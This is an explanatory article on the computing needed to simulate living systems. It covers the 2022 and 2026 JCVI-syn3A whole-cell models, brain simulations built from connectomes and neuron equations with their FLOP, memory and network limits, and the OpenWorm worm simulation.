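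The program passes each method's results to the others at regular intervals. New enzymes speed up metabolism, and metabolism supplies the building blocks that determine how fast the chromosome can replicate. New lipids and membrane proteins enlarge the cell's surface, which makes more room inside. When the chromosome moves, its genes end up in different cubes.

The intervals have to be short. In a newborn JCVI-syn3A cell, a concentration of one millimole per litre amounts to only about 20,000 molecules, and the cell uses some 35,000 molecules of ATP per second. If the simulation ran gene expression for many seconds without an update, it could use energy that the cell no longer had.

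### Earlier whole-cell models

Karr and colleagues built the first whole-cell model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with 525 genes. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* describes the model as 28 submodels of separate processes, linked by 16 shared variables such as the numbers of RNA and protein molecules. The program ran each process on its own for one simulated second, then combined the results.

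For metabolism, Karr and colleagues used flux balance analysis, which needs far fewer measured rates. It assumes that the cell makes each substance exactly as fast as it uses it, then finds the reaction rates that best serve a goal, such as fast growth, under that constraint. The other processes still needed a lot of data. The review *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model has 1,900 parameters, drawn from over 900 publications, and nearly 3,000 pages of code.

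Running the model took little computing, about one day on one processor core for each simulated cell. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports a run time of 10 hours on a 128-core cluster, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. The team simulated 128 normal cells, so the two figures roughly agree if each cell ran on its own core.

Researchers at Stanford then modelled *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium and the one biologists know best. The version Macklin and colleagues published in 2020 was also used to check data from many sources against each other. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* explains that running the model exposed measurements that were inconsistent with how the cell functions. Whole-cell models are useful for this even when the simulation is imperfect, because two measurements can each look reasonable and still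 be impossible in the same cell.

The 2022 model of JCVI-syn3A was the first of these to give molecules positions throughout the cell. It had 7,765 kinds of molecules and intermediates and over 7,200 reactions. Simulating 20 minutes of the cell's life took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU, and Thornburg and colleagues did this for eight cells. They stopped at 20 minutes partly because of the computing required, and partly because the spatial version couldn't yet simulate growth or DNA replication. A well-stirred version, which didn't track positions, simulated up to 120 minutes in about four hours on ordinary processors.

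Tracking the molecules' positions changed the results. mRNAs lasted 1.97 minutes on average in the spatial version and 3.4 minutes in the well-stirred one, compared with about 2 minutes in experiments on a related bacterium. The well-stirred version also took some of its rates from the spatial one, such as how often an mRNA meets the machinery that destroys it.

Of 207 well-stirred cells simulated in the 2022 work, 33 ran out of a molecule they needed to take in glucose and stopped growing. JCVI-syn3A's designers had removed the gene for glucokinase, an enzyme that would give the cell another way to process glucose. When Thornburg and colleagues put the enzyme back into the simulation, the failing cells recovered. They had not yet tested this prediction in the living bacterium.

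### Fifty simulated life cycles

The 2026 model covers the whole cell cycle, including growth, DNA replication and division. The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the team ran 50 simulations on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, using 15,000 GPU-hours. Each simulation took four to six days on two GPUs, one of which handled only the chromosome. Before the chromosome had its own GPU, simulating it nearly doubled the running time.

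In the average simulated cell, the chromosome starts to copy itself after 5 minutes and finishes after 50. The cell's volume doubles by 65 minutes, but its surface area takes until 105 because a sphere with twice the volume has only 59% more surface, whereas two separate cells need 100% more. For the last 40 minutes, the cell therefore adds membrane at constant volume and changes from a sphere into a dumbbell, then into two smaller spheres.

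The simulated cell cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real bacterium's 105-minute doubling time. How impressive this is depends on which measurements went into the model. They included the cell's starting size and ribosome positions, from electron microscope images, and measured protein counts. Most reaction rates came from related organisms. For the 2022 version, Thornburg and colleagues had to estimate the starting concentrations of small molecules by scaling measurements from *E. coli*. For the 2026 version, the team used fluorescence images to constrain the cell's growth.

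Thornburg and colleagues report that the 2026 model reproduces several other measurements, including mRNA lifetimes, the distribution of proteins and the number of ribosomes. It also predicts how much daughter cells differ from one another. According to ScienceBlog, each molecule has a roughly even chance of going to either daughter.

Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Maytin and colleagues use a DNA copying speed of 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in another *Mycoplasma*. Copying starts at one point on the circular chromosome and proceeds in both directions, so 543,000 base pairs take about 45 minutes at that speed. *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, from the newsletter Plenty of Room, gives 46 minutes for the whole-cell model and describes this as matching experiment. If the whole-cell model has the same top speed, its copying time follows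 almost directly from that input.

The doubling time wasn't a blind prediction either, because the team repeatedly refined the simulations by comparing them with experiments, according to the University of Illinois. In 2022, for example, the measured numbers of two enzymes were so low that they severely limited lipid production, so the modellers raised them to values typical of other bacteria. This was reasonable because the measuring method tends to undercount proteins of this type. But the change could affect the doubling time, since lipids help determine how fast the cell's surface grows, and the surface determines when the cell divides.

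A third comparison uses the ratio of DNA copies near the point where copying starts to those near the point where it ends. The 2026 model gives 1.28, close to the team's measurement of roughly 1.2 by DNA sequencing. In 2022, the group had measured a ratio of more than three with a different method, and its model at the time couldn't produce a ratio above two. The two experiments may have used cells at different stages of growth, but the better fit in 2026 comes at least partly from a change in the measurement.

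The two models also differ in how many of the enzymes that copy genes into RNA are active. In the 2022 spatial model, about 34% were active early in the cell cycle. ScienceBlog gives roughly 70% for the 2026 model. Part of the difference may come from how each model counts an active enzyme, and from the stage of the cycle. Even so, the well-stirred 2022 cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes and the 2026 cells in about 105, so a realistic doubling time is weak evidence that the molecular activity behind it is right.

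### What the model leaves out

Cells often have several ribosomes reading the same mRNA at once. The 2026 model doesn't allow this, and it makes too little of some proteins, especially large ones. It also has no detailed model of the ring of proteins that pinches the cell in two. The 2022 version left out known regulatory proteins and RNA switches. About a fifth of the bacterium's protein-coding genes have no clear function, so modellers can't include what they do.

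The most obvious patch in the model is a force of about 12 piconewtons that pushes the two copies of the chromosome apart. Without it, the copies in the 2026 simulations would not have separated. Real cells have no such force, so this part of the model produces the right output from the wrong cause.

Maytin and colleagues later looked for a natural replacement. Real cells have SMC complexes, proteins that attach to DNA and pull it into loops. Whether the loops can separate the chromosomes depends mainly on

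loop coverage = *N* × *v* × *τ* / *L*

where *N* is the number of complexes on a chromosome, *v* is how fast each one pulls in DNA, *τ* is how long it stays attached and *L* is the chromosome's length. In most runs, the chromosomes separated without the artificial force when the coverage was above 1. In the whole-cell model, each complex stayed attached for only 4 seconds, which gave a coverage of 0.18. Measurements in other bacteria suggest about a minute or more, and times of 50 to 100 seconds were long enough in the new simulations.

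The repair is incomplete. The complexes had to move at 200 to 500 base pairs per second, and a speed of 100, similar to the bacterium's copying speed, was too slow. To match experimental data on which parts of the DNA touch each other, Maytin and colleagues had to keep the complexes attached for about 2,500 seconds, far longer than anyone has observed. They also simulated only the chromosome in this part of their work, with simple growth curves in place of metabolism and gene expression.

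In both models the DNA contracts and pushes ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, whereas microscope images show the ribosomes spread almost evenly. Maytin and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises partly because their model lacks electric repulsion between DNA strands. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* attributes the even spread to the cell's many positively charged proteins. An atom-level simulation includes these charges automatically, but the builders of a reaction-level model have to notice that they matter and add them.

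### The computing for one cell cycle

Dividing 15,000 GPU-hours by 50 cells gives 300 GPU-hours per cycle. Two GPUs running for four to six days would be 190 to 290, so 300 is slightly high. The GPUs were NVIDIA A100s, which have a peak speed of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. One cycle therefore takes

300 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

Simulating the cell in real time would take hardware with a peak speed of about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to about 25 Rubin chips. The actual runs were 55 to 80 times slower than the real bacterium. The chips used in those runs probably did much less arithmetic than their peak speed allows, because moving molecules between cubes mostly involves reading memory and drawing random numbers.

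The FLOP figures in the table are rough conversions from the models' reported running times. They assume about 10^10 FLOP/s for a processor core, one core for each well-stirred cell, and a GPU running at its 32-bit peak.

| Model | Simulated time | Reported computing | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium*, 2012 | one cell cycle | about 1 core-day | 10^15 |
| JCVI-syn3A, well stirred, 2022 | up to 120 minutes | about 4 hours | 10^14 |
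| JCVI-syn3A, spatial, 2022 | 20 minutes | 8 to 10 GPU-hours | 5 × 10^17 |
| JCVI-syn3A, spatial, 2026 | 105 minutes | 300 GPU-hours | 2 × 10^19 |
| JCVI-syn3A, every atom | 105 minutes | nobody has run it | 10^33 |

Adding positions and a moving chromosome raised the computing required about 100,000-fold. Following every atom would raise it by another factor of 5 × 10^13. The largest AI training runs use 10^27 FLOP, which would be enough to simulate about 50 million cell cycles at the reaction level.

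The formula for the computing required shows where the saving comes from. The figures for molecules are based on a time step of 20 microseconds and exclude the small molecules, which the differential equations handle together.

| | Atoms | Molecules and reactions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 × 10^9 | about 10^5 | 6 × 10^4 |
| Steps per cell cycle | 3 × 10^18 | about 3 × 10^8 | 10^10 |
| FLOP per unit per step | 5 × 10^4 | about 7 × 10^5 | 0.07 |
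| Total FLOP | 10^33 | 2 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^13 |

The longer steps account for most of the saving and for the shorter running time. On these assumptions, the 2026 simulations ran at roughly 700 steps per second, compared with 1,000 for ordinary molecular dynamics programs. They finished within a week because they needed ten billion times fewer steps.

The shortcut makes the model dependent on measured reaction rates. An atom-level simulation with an accurate force field could calculate how tightly a drug binds to a protein from the shapes and charges of the two molecules, whereas a whole-cell model must be given that number. It can simulate deleting a gene by setting the gene's output to zero, but it has no rate to use for a mutation that slightly bends an enzyme or for an untested antibiotic.

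Checking the 7,200 reaction rates by changing each one once, with one simulated cell per change, would take about 2 million GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the cells behave randomly, a small effect would show up only in the average of many runs. Building a reliable model can therefore take many thousands of times more computing than running it once.

### From a minimal cell to a human one

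Nobody has simulated *E. coli* or a human cell the way JCVI-syn3A has been simulated, but the 2026 figures allow a rough extrapolation. The simplest assumption is that, with the same cubes and time steps, the computing needed grows in proportion to the cell's volume and the length of its cycle.

An *E. coli* cell has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, 30 times that of a newborn JCVI-syn3A, and its chromosome is about nine times longer. A 105-minute cycle would then take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 9,000 hours on one A100, which a university supercomputer could easily provide.

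For a human cell, White's figure of 10^14 atoms is about 17,000 times the number in the JCVI-syn3A model. A 24-hour cycle is also 14 times longer:

2 × 10^19 × 17,000 × 14 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about half a percent of the arithmetic in the largest AI training runs. At the speed of the 2026 simulations, it would take about 34,000 A100s running for 70 days, if the program could use that many chips without slowing down.

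The most important assumption is that a larger cell needs no more computing per second, per cubic micrometre, than JCVI-syn3A does. It could need less, because many proteins in a human cell have so many copies that smooth equations could replace simulating random events, at least where position isn't important.

Long chromosomes are the main reason to expect to need more computing. For most of the cell cycle, Maytin and colleagues' model simulates the DNA chain's motion in about 1.1 million steps of 25 nanoseconds for each simulated minute. Those steps cover only 28 milliseconds of motion, about 1/2,000 of the minute. Maytin and colleagues argue that this shortcut still gives roughly the shape the DNA would settle into, though they concede that it may be compensating for missing physics.

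The shortcut relies on DNA settling quickly, and in simple polymer theories the settling time grows at least with the square of a chain's length. A typical human chromosome is over 200 times longer than that of JCVI-syn3A, so it may never settle during a cell's life, and the model would then have to follow its motion throughout. If the chromosome takes half the computing, as it did in the 2026 simulations, following all of its motion would multiply the total by about 1,000. A human cell would then need 5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as much as the largest AI training runs. Simulating a full day would take 3.5 trillion steps, or 110 years at 1,000 steps per second.

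## Running a brain from its wiring diagram

Simulating the reactions inside all 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 5 × 10^30 FLOP/s, at the rate estimated above for one human cell. One simulated second would need as much arithmetic as 5,000 of the largest AI training runs. Most brain models avoid this by treating a neuron as an electrical device. They track its voltage and spikes, the millisecond-long pulses that neurons send to each other, and leave out most of the underlying chemistry.

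A brain simulation ideally starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The map is static, so to make it run, a modeller has to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs and another for how each synapse passes on a spike.

### Turning the map into equations

The simplest common rule treats the neuron as a single point with one voltage that leaks away over time. At each step the program computes

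*u*(new) = *u* + (Δ*t*/*τ*)(*u*₀ − *u* + *R* × *I*)

where *u* is the voltage, *u*₀ its resting value, *τ* the time the voltage takes to leak away, *I* the incoming current and *R* the resistance of the cell's membrane. When *u* passes a threshold, the neuron spikes and the program resets the voltage. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Suppose that *τ* is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. A steady input strong enough to raise the voltage by 25 millivolts makes the neuron spike about 31 times per second, while an input worth 15 millivolts never makes it spike at all.

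Each spike then changes the current in every neuron it reaches, after a short delay, by an amount called the synaptic weight. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are but don't directly show their weights. Modellers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in, and make the weight positive or negative depending on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others. The size of a synapse can also help estimate its weight. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in mouse cortex in which size reliably predicted a synapse's strength.

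More detailed neuron models include the ion channels that produce the spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, gives the rate of change of the voltage *V* as

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*n*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃)

The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, each *g* is the maximum conductance of one pathway, and each *E* is the voltage at which that pathway's current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels have opened, and each needs its own equation.

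Real neurons also have long branches, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A compartment model divides the neuron into pieces, each with its own equations, and current flows between neighbouring pieces in proportion to their voltage difference. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but some models use hundreds.

Synapses also change in strength. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's store of transmitter, which then refills. If every spike uses half the store, a second spike straight after the first has only half the effect. This change fades within seconds, while long-term plasticity, which neuroscientists think underlies memory, lasts for hours or more. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron spikes a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when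 the order is reversed.

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues' review of neuron models. The last two come from their data files, as reported in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post.

| Model | What it tracks | FLOP per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | one voltage | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich neuron | voltage and a recovery variable | 10 to 40, or over 1,000 for high accuracy |
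| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, one compartment | voltage and ion channels | a few hundred to over 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, five compartments | the same for each compartment | 3,450 |
| Tsodyks-Markram synapse | transmitter store, release and current | 80 |

With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the last two rows come to 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse at each step. The integrate-and-fire neuron takes at most about 4 operations per step.

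### An estimate for the human brain

The LessWrong post works out the total for a human brain with five-compartment neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation, but the arithmetic is easy to check. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, at 10,000 steps per second:

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 345 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

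synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The synapses take 98% of the arithmetic, so replacing the neurons with the simplest kind would save almost nothing. At this rate, one of the largest AI training runs uses enough arithmetic to simulate a brain for a little over two years. Running the simulation in real time would take about 108,000 Rubin chips working at their peak 32-bit speed.

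Most of that work is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, spikes between one and five times per second, so a program that updates each synapse 10,000 times per second makes nearly all of its updates when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay along a known curve, so an event-driven program can skip to the next spike and calculate their values directly. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike per second each synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

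The total for the brain then falls to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nearly all of this goes to the neurons, because their voltages change continuously and still need updating at every step. According to the post, the saving in practice would probably be 10- to 50-fold, because keeping track of scattered spikes takes extra work.

### The estimates from 2008 and 2020

Sandberg and Bostrom made a table of this kind in 2008, with one row for each level of detail they considered. These are their figures for a human brain in real time:

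| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Ion channels and voltages in each compartment | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The levels that most experts chose in the 2007 poll run from the second row to the fourth, a ten-million-fold range. The table is now mainly of historical interest, because it relies on guesses about the number of compartments, time steps and molecules, but several of its rows have held up well against later simulations.

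In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a much lower range in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Most of his estimates based on the brain's mechanisms lay between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. But he was estimating the computing a machine needs to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software. That machine would not need anything that corresponds to a particular neuron, so his figure is of little use for estimating how much computing an emulation needs, and the two estimates can both be right.

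### Hardware for a worm, a fly, a mouse and a human

The FLOP/s column below uses the same operation counts for other animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, provides the neuron and synapse counts for the three smaller animals and the memory figures for mouse and human. The mouse's synapse count assumes that synapse density is uniform throughout its brain.

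| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s, updating every synapse at every step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 300 | 6,200 | 1.5 × 10^9 | far less than one GPU has |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 4.5 × 10^12 | less than one GPU has |
| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |

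The web edition's own estimates are similar, at 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse and about 10^19 for the human. The survey's lower figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons is roughly what an event-driven program would need. The worm and fly simulations each fit on one GPU. Schons (2026) estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would take about 20 GPUs, and a human one 20,000.

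Those GPU counts depend more on memory than on arithmetic. An AI model reuses each number it fetches from memory many times, because it multiplies large blocks of numbers together. A brain model fetches the state of a synapse, does a handful of operations and moves on to another synapse somewhere else in memory. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the program reads all of them at every step, a human brain model has to move

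1.7 × 10^14 × 16 × 10^4 = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second

An NVIDIA H100 chip can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many H100s it would take to simulate a human brain in real time if only one of the three limits applied. The event-driven figure for moving data assumes that scattered reads run at 10% to 30% of the chip's top rate.

| Limit | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives |
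|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data to and from memory | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Holding the model in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The event-driven method removes most of the arithmetic and data traffic, but the chips still have to store every synapse, even the idle ones. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the memory needed per synapse. The LessWrong post estimates that simulating a human brain with plasticity would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The lower end assumes that a modeller could delete most of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown.

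Chips must also send spikes to one another, in messages too small for networks to handle efficiently. In a 2026 human-scale run, which Feng, Lyu and colleagues describe in *CerebroSim* (2026), the average message was 357 bytes, but network links need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so the program bundles them together.

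This also limits how fast an emulation could run. At five times real time, each 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in 20 microseconds. By the post's estimate, 20,000 H100s would need 11 of those microseconds for the neurons alone. At 100 times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross one link of a supercomputer's network.

Faster chips will help less than one might expect because memory and the links between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links.

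All these figures are for running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to measurements requires many runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little published data to estimate how much computing that would take. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes large spiking models as poorly suited to such repeated runs, which is one reason to expect fitting to take far more computing than running the finished model.

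### The largest runs so far

The usual measure of a simulation's speed is its real-time factor, which *Constructive community race* (2025) defines as the computer's running time divided by the biological time simulated.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 50 million | one GPU is enough | — |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | up to 32 |
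| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
| Human scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | — |

**The fruit fly.** The fly model is the only one of the four that uses a complete wiring diagram of a real brain. Its integrate-and-fire neurons are connected according to FlyWire, a connectome that took researchers about five years to assemble. Schons reports that the team that built the model at the University of California, Berkeley, activated its sugar-sensing taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced activity involved in feeding and grooming.

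This is impressive, because the connectome came from dead tissue and nobody had trained the model on the behaviour. But the test covered a small part of what a fly does. Most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model did not fly, court or learn. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a stricter test for a simulated worm, which would suit a fly equally well. The simulation should respond to a poke or a light as the real animal would, and its behaviour should not drift further from the animal's over time. The fly model meets the first requirement for a few inputs, but its builders have not shown that it meets the second.

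**The mouse cortex.** The simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, models each neuron in far more detail, dividing it into hundreds of compartments. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, supplied measured properties of cell types and an atlas of the connections between 86 regions of the cortex. No connectome of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the individual connections are not those of any real mouse. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, as saying that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

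The institute calls the run a technical milestone. It shows the cortex at rest, and the announcement reports no comparison between the simulated activity and recordings from a living mouse. The run is more useful as a measurement of computing. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so one simulated second took up to

7.3 × 10^15 × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP

or 2.6 × 10^10 for each neuron and its synapses. That is about a hundred times more than the same neuron would need in the five-compartment model. If human neurons needed the same amount, a human brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, within a factor of five of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 for this level. The arithmetic in the largest AI training runs would then simulate about five days.

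**The human scale.** In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, so it took about ten hours. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs. The team gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan shows bundles of fibres but not individual neurons.

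The 2026 run by Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University has a more realistic 100 trillion synapses. It divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. MRI scans determine how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. Within a block, the program follows a standard circuit diagram and draws the weights and delays at random. The weights never change, so the model can't learn.

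One of the run's main technical advances depends on this lack of detail. Because the synapses are random, the program can discard them and regenerate the same ones from a stored seed whenever a neuron spikes. In a test on under 1% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method could not work for a connectome, whose individual connections must be stored, or for a brain that learns, since every changed weight would need storing. The figure of 100 trillion synapses therefore makes the run look closer to a human emulation than it is.

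The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the LineShine nodes' peak. The Fugaku run reached under 2% of that machine's peak. Feng and colleagues don't report a real-time factor. As evidence of realism, they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a region that processes touch, in a normal state and with epilepsy, and describe how the patterns differ. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between such simulations and fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

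A much smaller model of the human brain has been better tested against data. According to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, a model of one hemisphere of the cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, reproduced data ranging from the spiking of single neurons to how activity in different areas rises and falls together in fMRI. These matches are statistical, so they don't show that the model produces this activity by the same mechanisms as the brain.

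Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale of spikes. Both human-scale runs and the mouse cortex simulation fail the synapse condition. The human-scale runs show that computers can handle a network as big as a human brain, but they are not early versions of a particular brain or even of a typical one.

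The worm is good evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle. Simulating its brain takes about 10^9 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can handle, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. Yet the best worm models reproduce only basic movements. The summary edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data. Even in the worm, no one has recorded more than about half the neurons at once.

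### Which details matter

The estimates above assume that simulating voltages, spikes and synapses is enough. Researchers disagree about this, and Zanichelli and colleagues list many things that might also be necessary. The most prominent are gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators. They differ enormously in how much they affect the computing needed.

Gap junctions are pores that let current pass directly between two neurons. They are easy to miss in electron microscope images, and a model without them may behave wrongly. Adding them takes little computing. Current flows through them all the time, so the program has to update them at every step instead of only after a spike, but ten operations per junction per step would be plenty. If the human brain had one gap junction for every hundred synapses, they would add about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, around half the event-driven total.

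Glia are the brain's other cells, which supply neurons with nutrients, clear away neurotransmitter and influence how synapses work. Humans have about as many glia as neurons. Even if each one took as much arithmetic as a five-compartment neuron, including them would only double the event-driven total.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, spread through the tissue and change how many neurons respond to their inputs. Here the answer depends on how finely a model has to follow them. Suppose that it divides the brain into a million cubes, each about a millimetre wide, and tracks 100 substances with 100 steps per second and 10 operations per update. That takes

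10^6 × 100 × 100 × 10 = 10^11 FLOP/s

which is negligible. If the concentration next to each synapse matters, the cubes have to be about a micrometre wide. There are then 10^15 of them, and a small molecule crosses one in about half a millisecond, so the model needs some 2,000 steps per second:

10^15 × 100 × 2,000 × 10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The choice between the two changes the total for neuromodulators by ten powers of ten.

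A brain model would need the most computing if it had to follow the molecules inside each synapse. The LessWrong post describes a 2025 simulation of about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron's branch that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 core-hours. At 10^10 FLOP/s per core, that is 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for one spine, or 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP/s for 170 trillion synapses. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^30 for the locations of protein complexes and the figure of 5 × 10^30 for the reactions in every neuron. The computing used in one of the largest training runs would simulate less than a millisecond of brain activity. The spine simulation covered only one of the signalling pathways that change a synapse.

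How much biological detail a model needs probably depends on how long it must stay faithful. The fly model gets some responses right with no neuromodulators, no glia and the simplest possible neurons, which suggests that the wiring matters most for a second or so. Over hours and days, an animal's synapses change, and those changes depend on proteins and gene activity that the usual plasticity rules leave out.

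The LessWrong post supports this view with evidence from drugs and genes. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The post infers that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would be coherent but would drift from the original, as if it were on a drug.

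The evidence from drugs shows that molecules matter, but it is a weaker argument for simulating them, because a model might capture a drug's effect by changing a few weights or thresholds instead. The argument also depends on separating fast signalling from slow learning, and benzodiazepines, which act within an hour, don't separate the two cleanly.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to record activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual animals, using species small enough to measure thoroughly, to find out which details improve a model's predictions. There should be enough computing power for this. A fly model that needs a thousand times more arithmetic than the five-compartment version would run in real time on about 35 Rubin chips at peak speed. Simulating the molecules at all 50 million synapses would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s. At that rate, the arithmetic used in one of the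 largest AI training runs would be enough to simulate more than half an hour of a fly's life.

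## Simulating a whole body

Even a perfect brain model leaves out most of the animal. Neurons make up about 0.25% of the cells in a human body. The other cells digest food, fight infections, release hormones, heal wounds and grow, and the body also houses roughly as many bacteria as human cells. Many of these processes affect the brain, so a faithful simulation of a mouse's hunger, for example, would have to include its metabolism.

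The worm *C. elegans* is the natural animal to try first. It is a millimetre long, lives for about two weeks, and has 959 body cells as an adult hermaphrodite, the more common of its two sexes. Of those cells, 302 are neurons. Even in an animal this simple, the wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out a lot of the signalling. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells without a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how activity spreads between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The activity often spread differently from the connectome's predictions because of signals sent outside the synapses.

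### A worm made of particles

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aims to simulate a whole worm. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) sets the goal of statistically matching the behaviour of real worms in a variety of environments.

*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulation as a chain of steps. One program computes the voltages of the neurons and of the muscle cells they connect to. A muscle cell's voltage changes the amount of calcium inside it, and the calcium determines how hard the muscle pulls. A second program, Sibernetic, computes how those pulls move a soft body in a fluid.

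Sibernetic represents both the body and the fluid as particles. At each step it estimates the density around particle *i* from the particles nearby:

density at *i* = Σ *m*ⱼ *W*(*r*ᵢⱼ)

Here *m*ⱼ is the mass of particle *j*, *r*ᵢⱼ is its distance from particle *i*, and *W* is a weight that falls to zero a short distance from particle *i*. Water barely compresses, so the program raises the pressure wherever particles crowd together, which pushes them apart. It repeats this until the density is close to that of water.

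Sarma and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the simulated worm's level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could move but not sense. A roadmap from OpenWorm (2026) describes a working simulation with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscle cells and about 100,000 particles, in which signals still run only one way.

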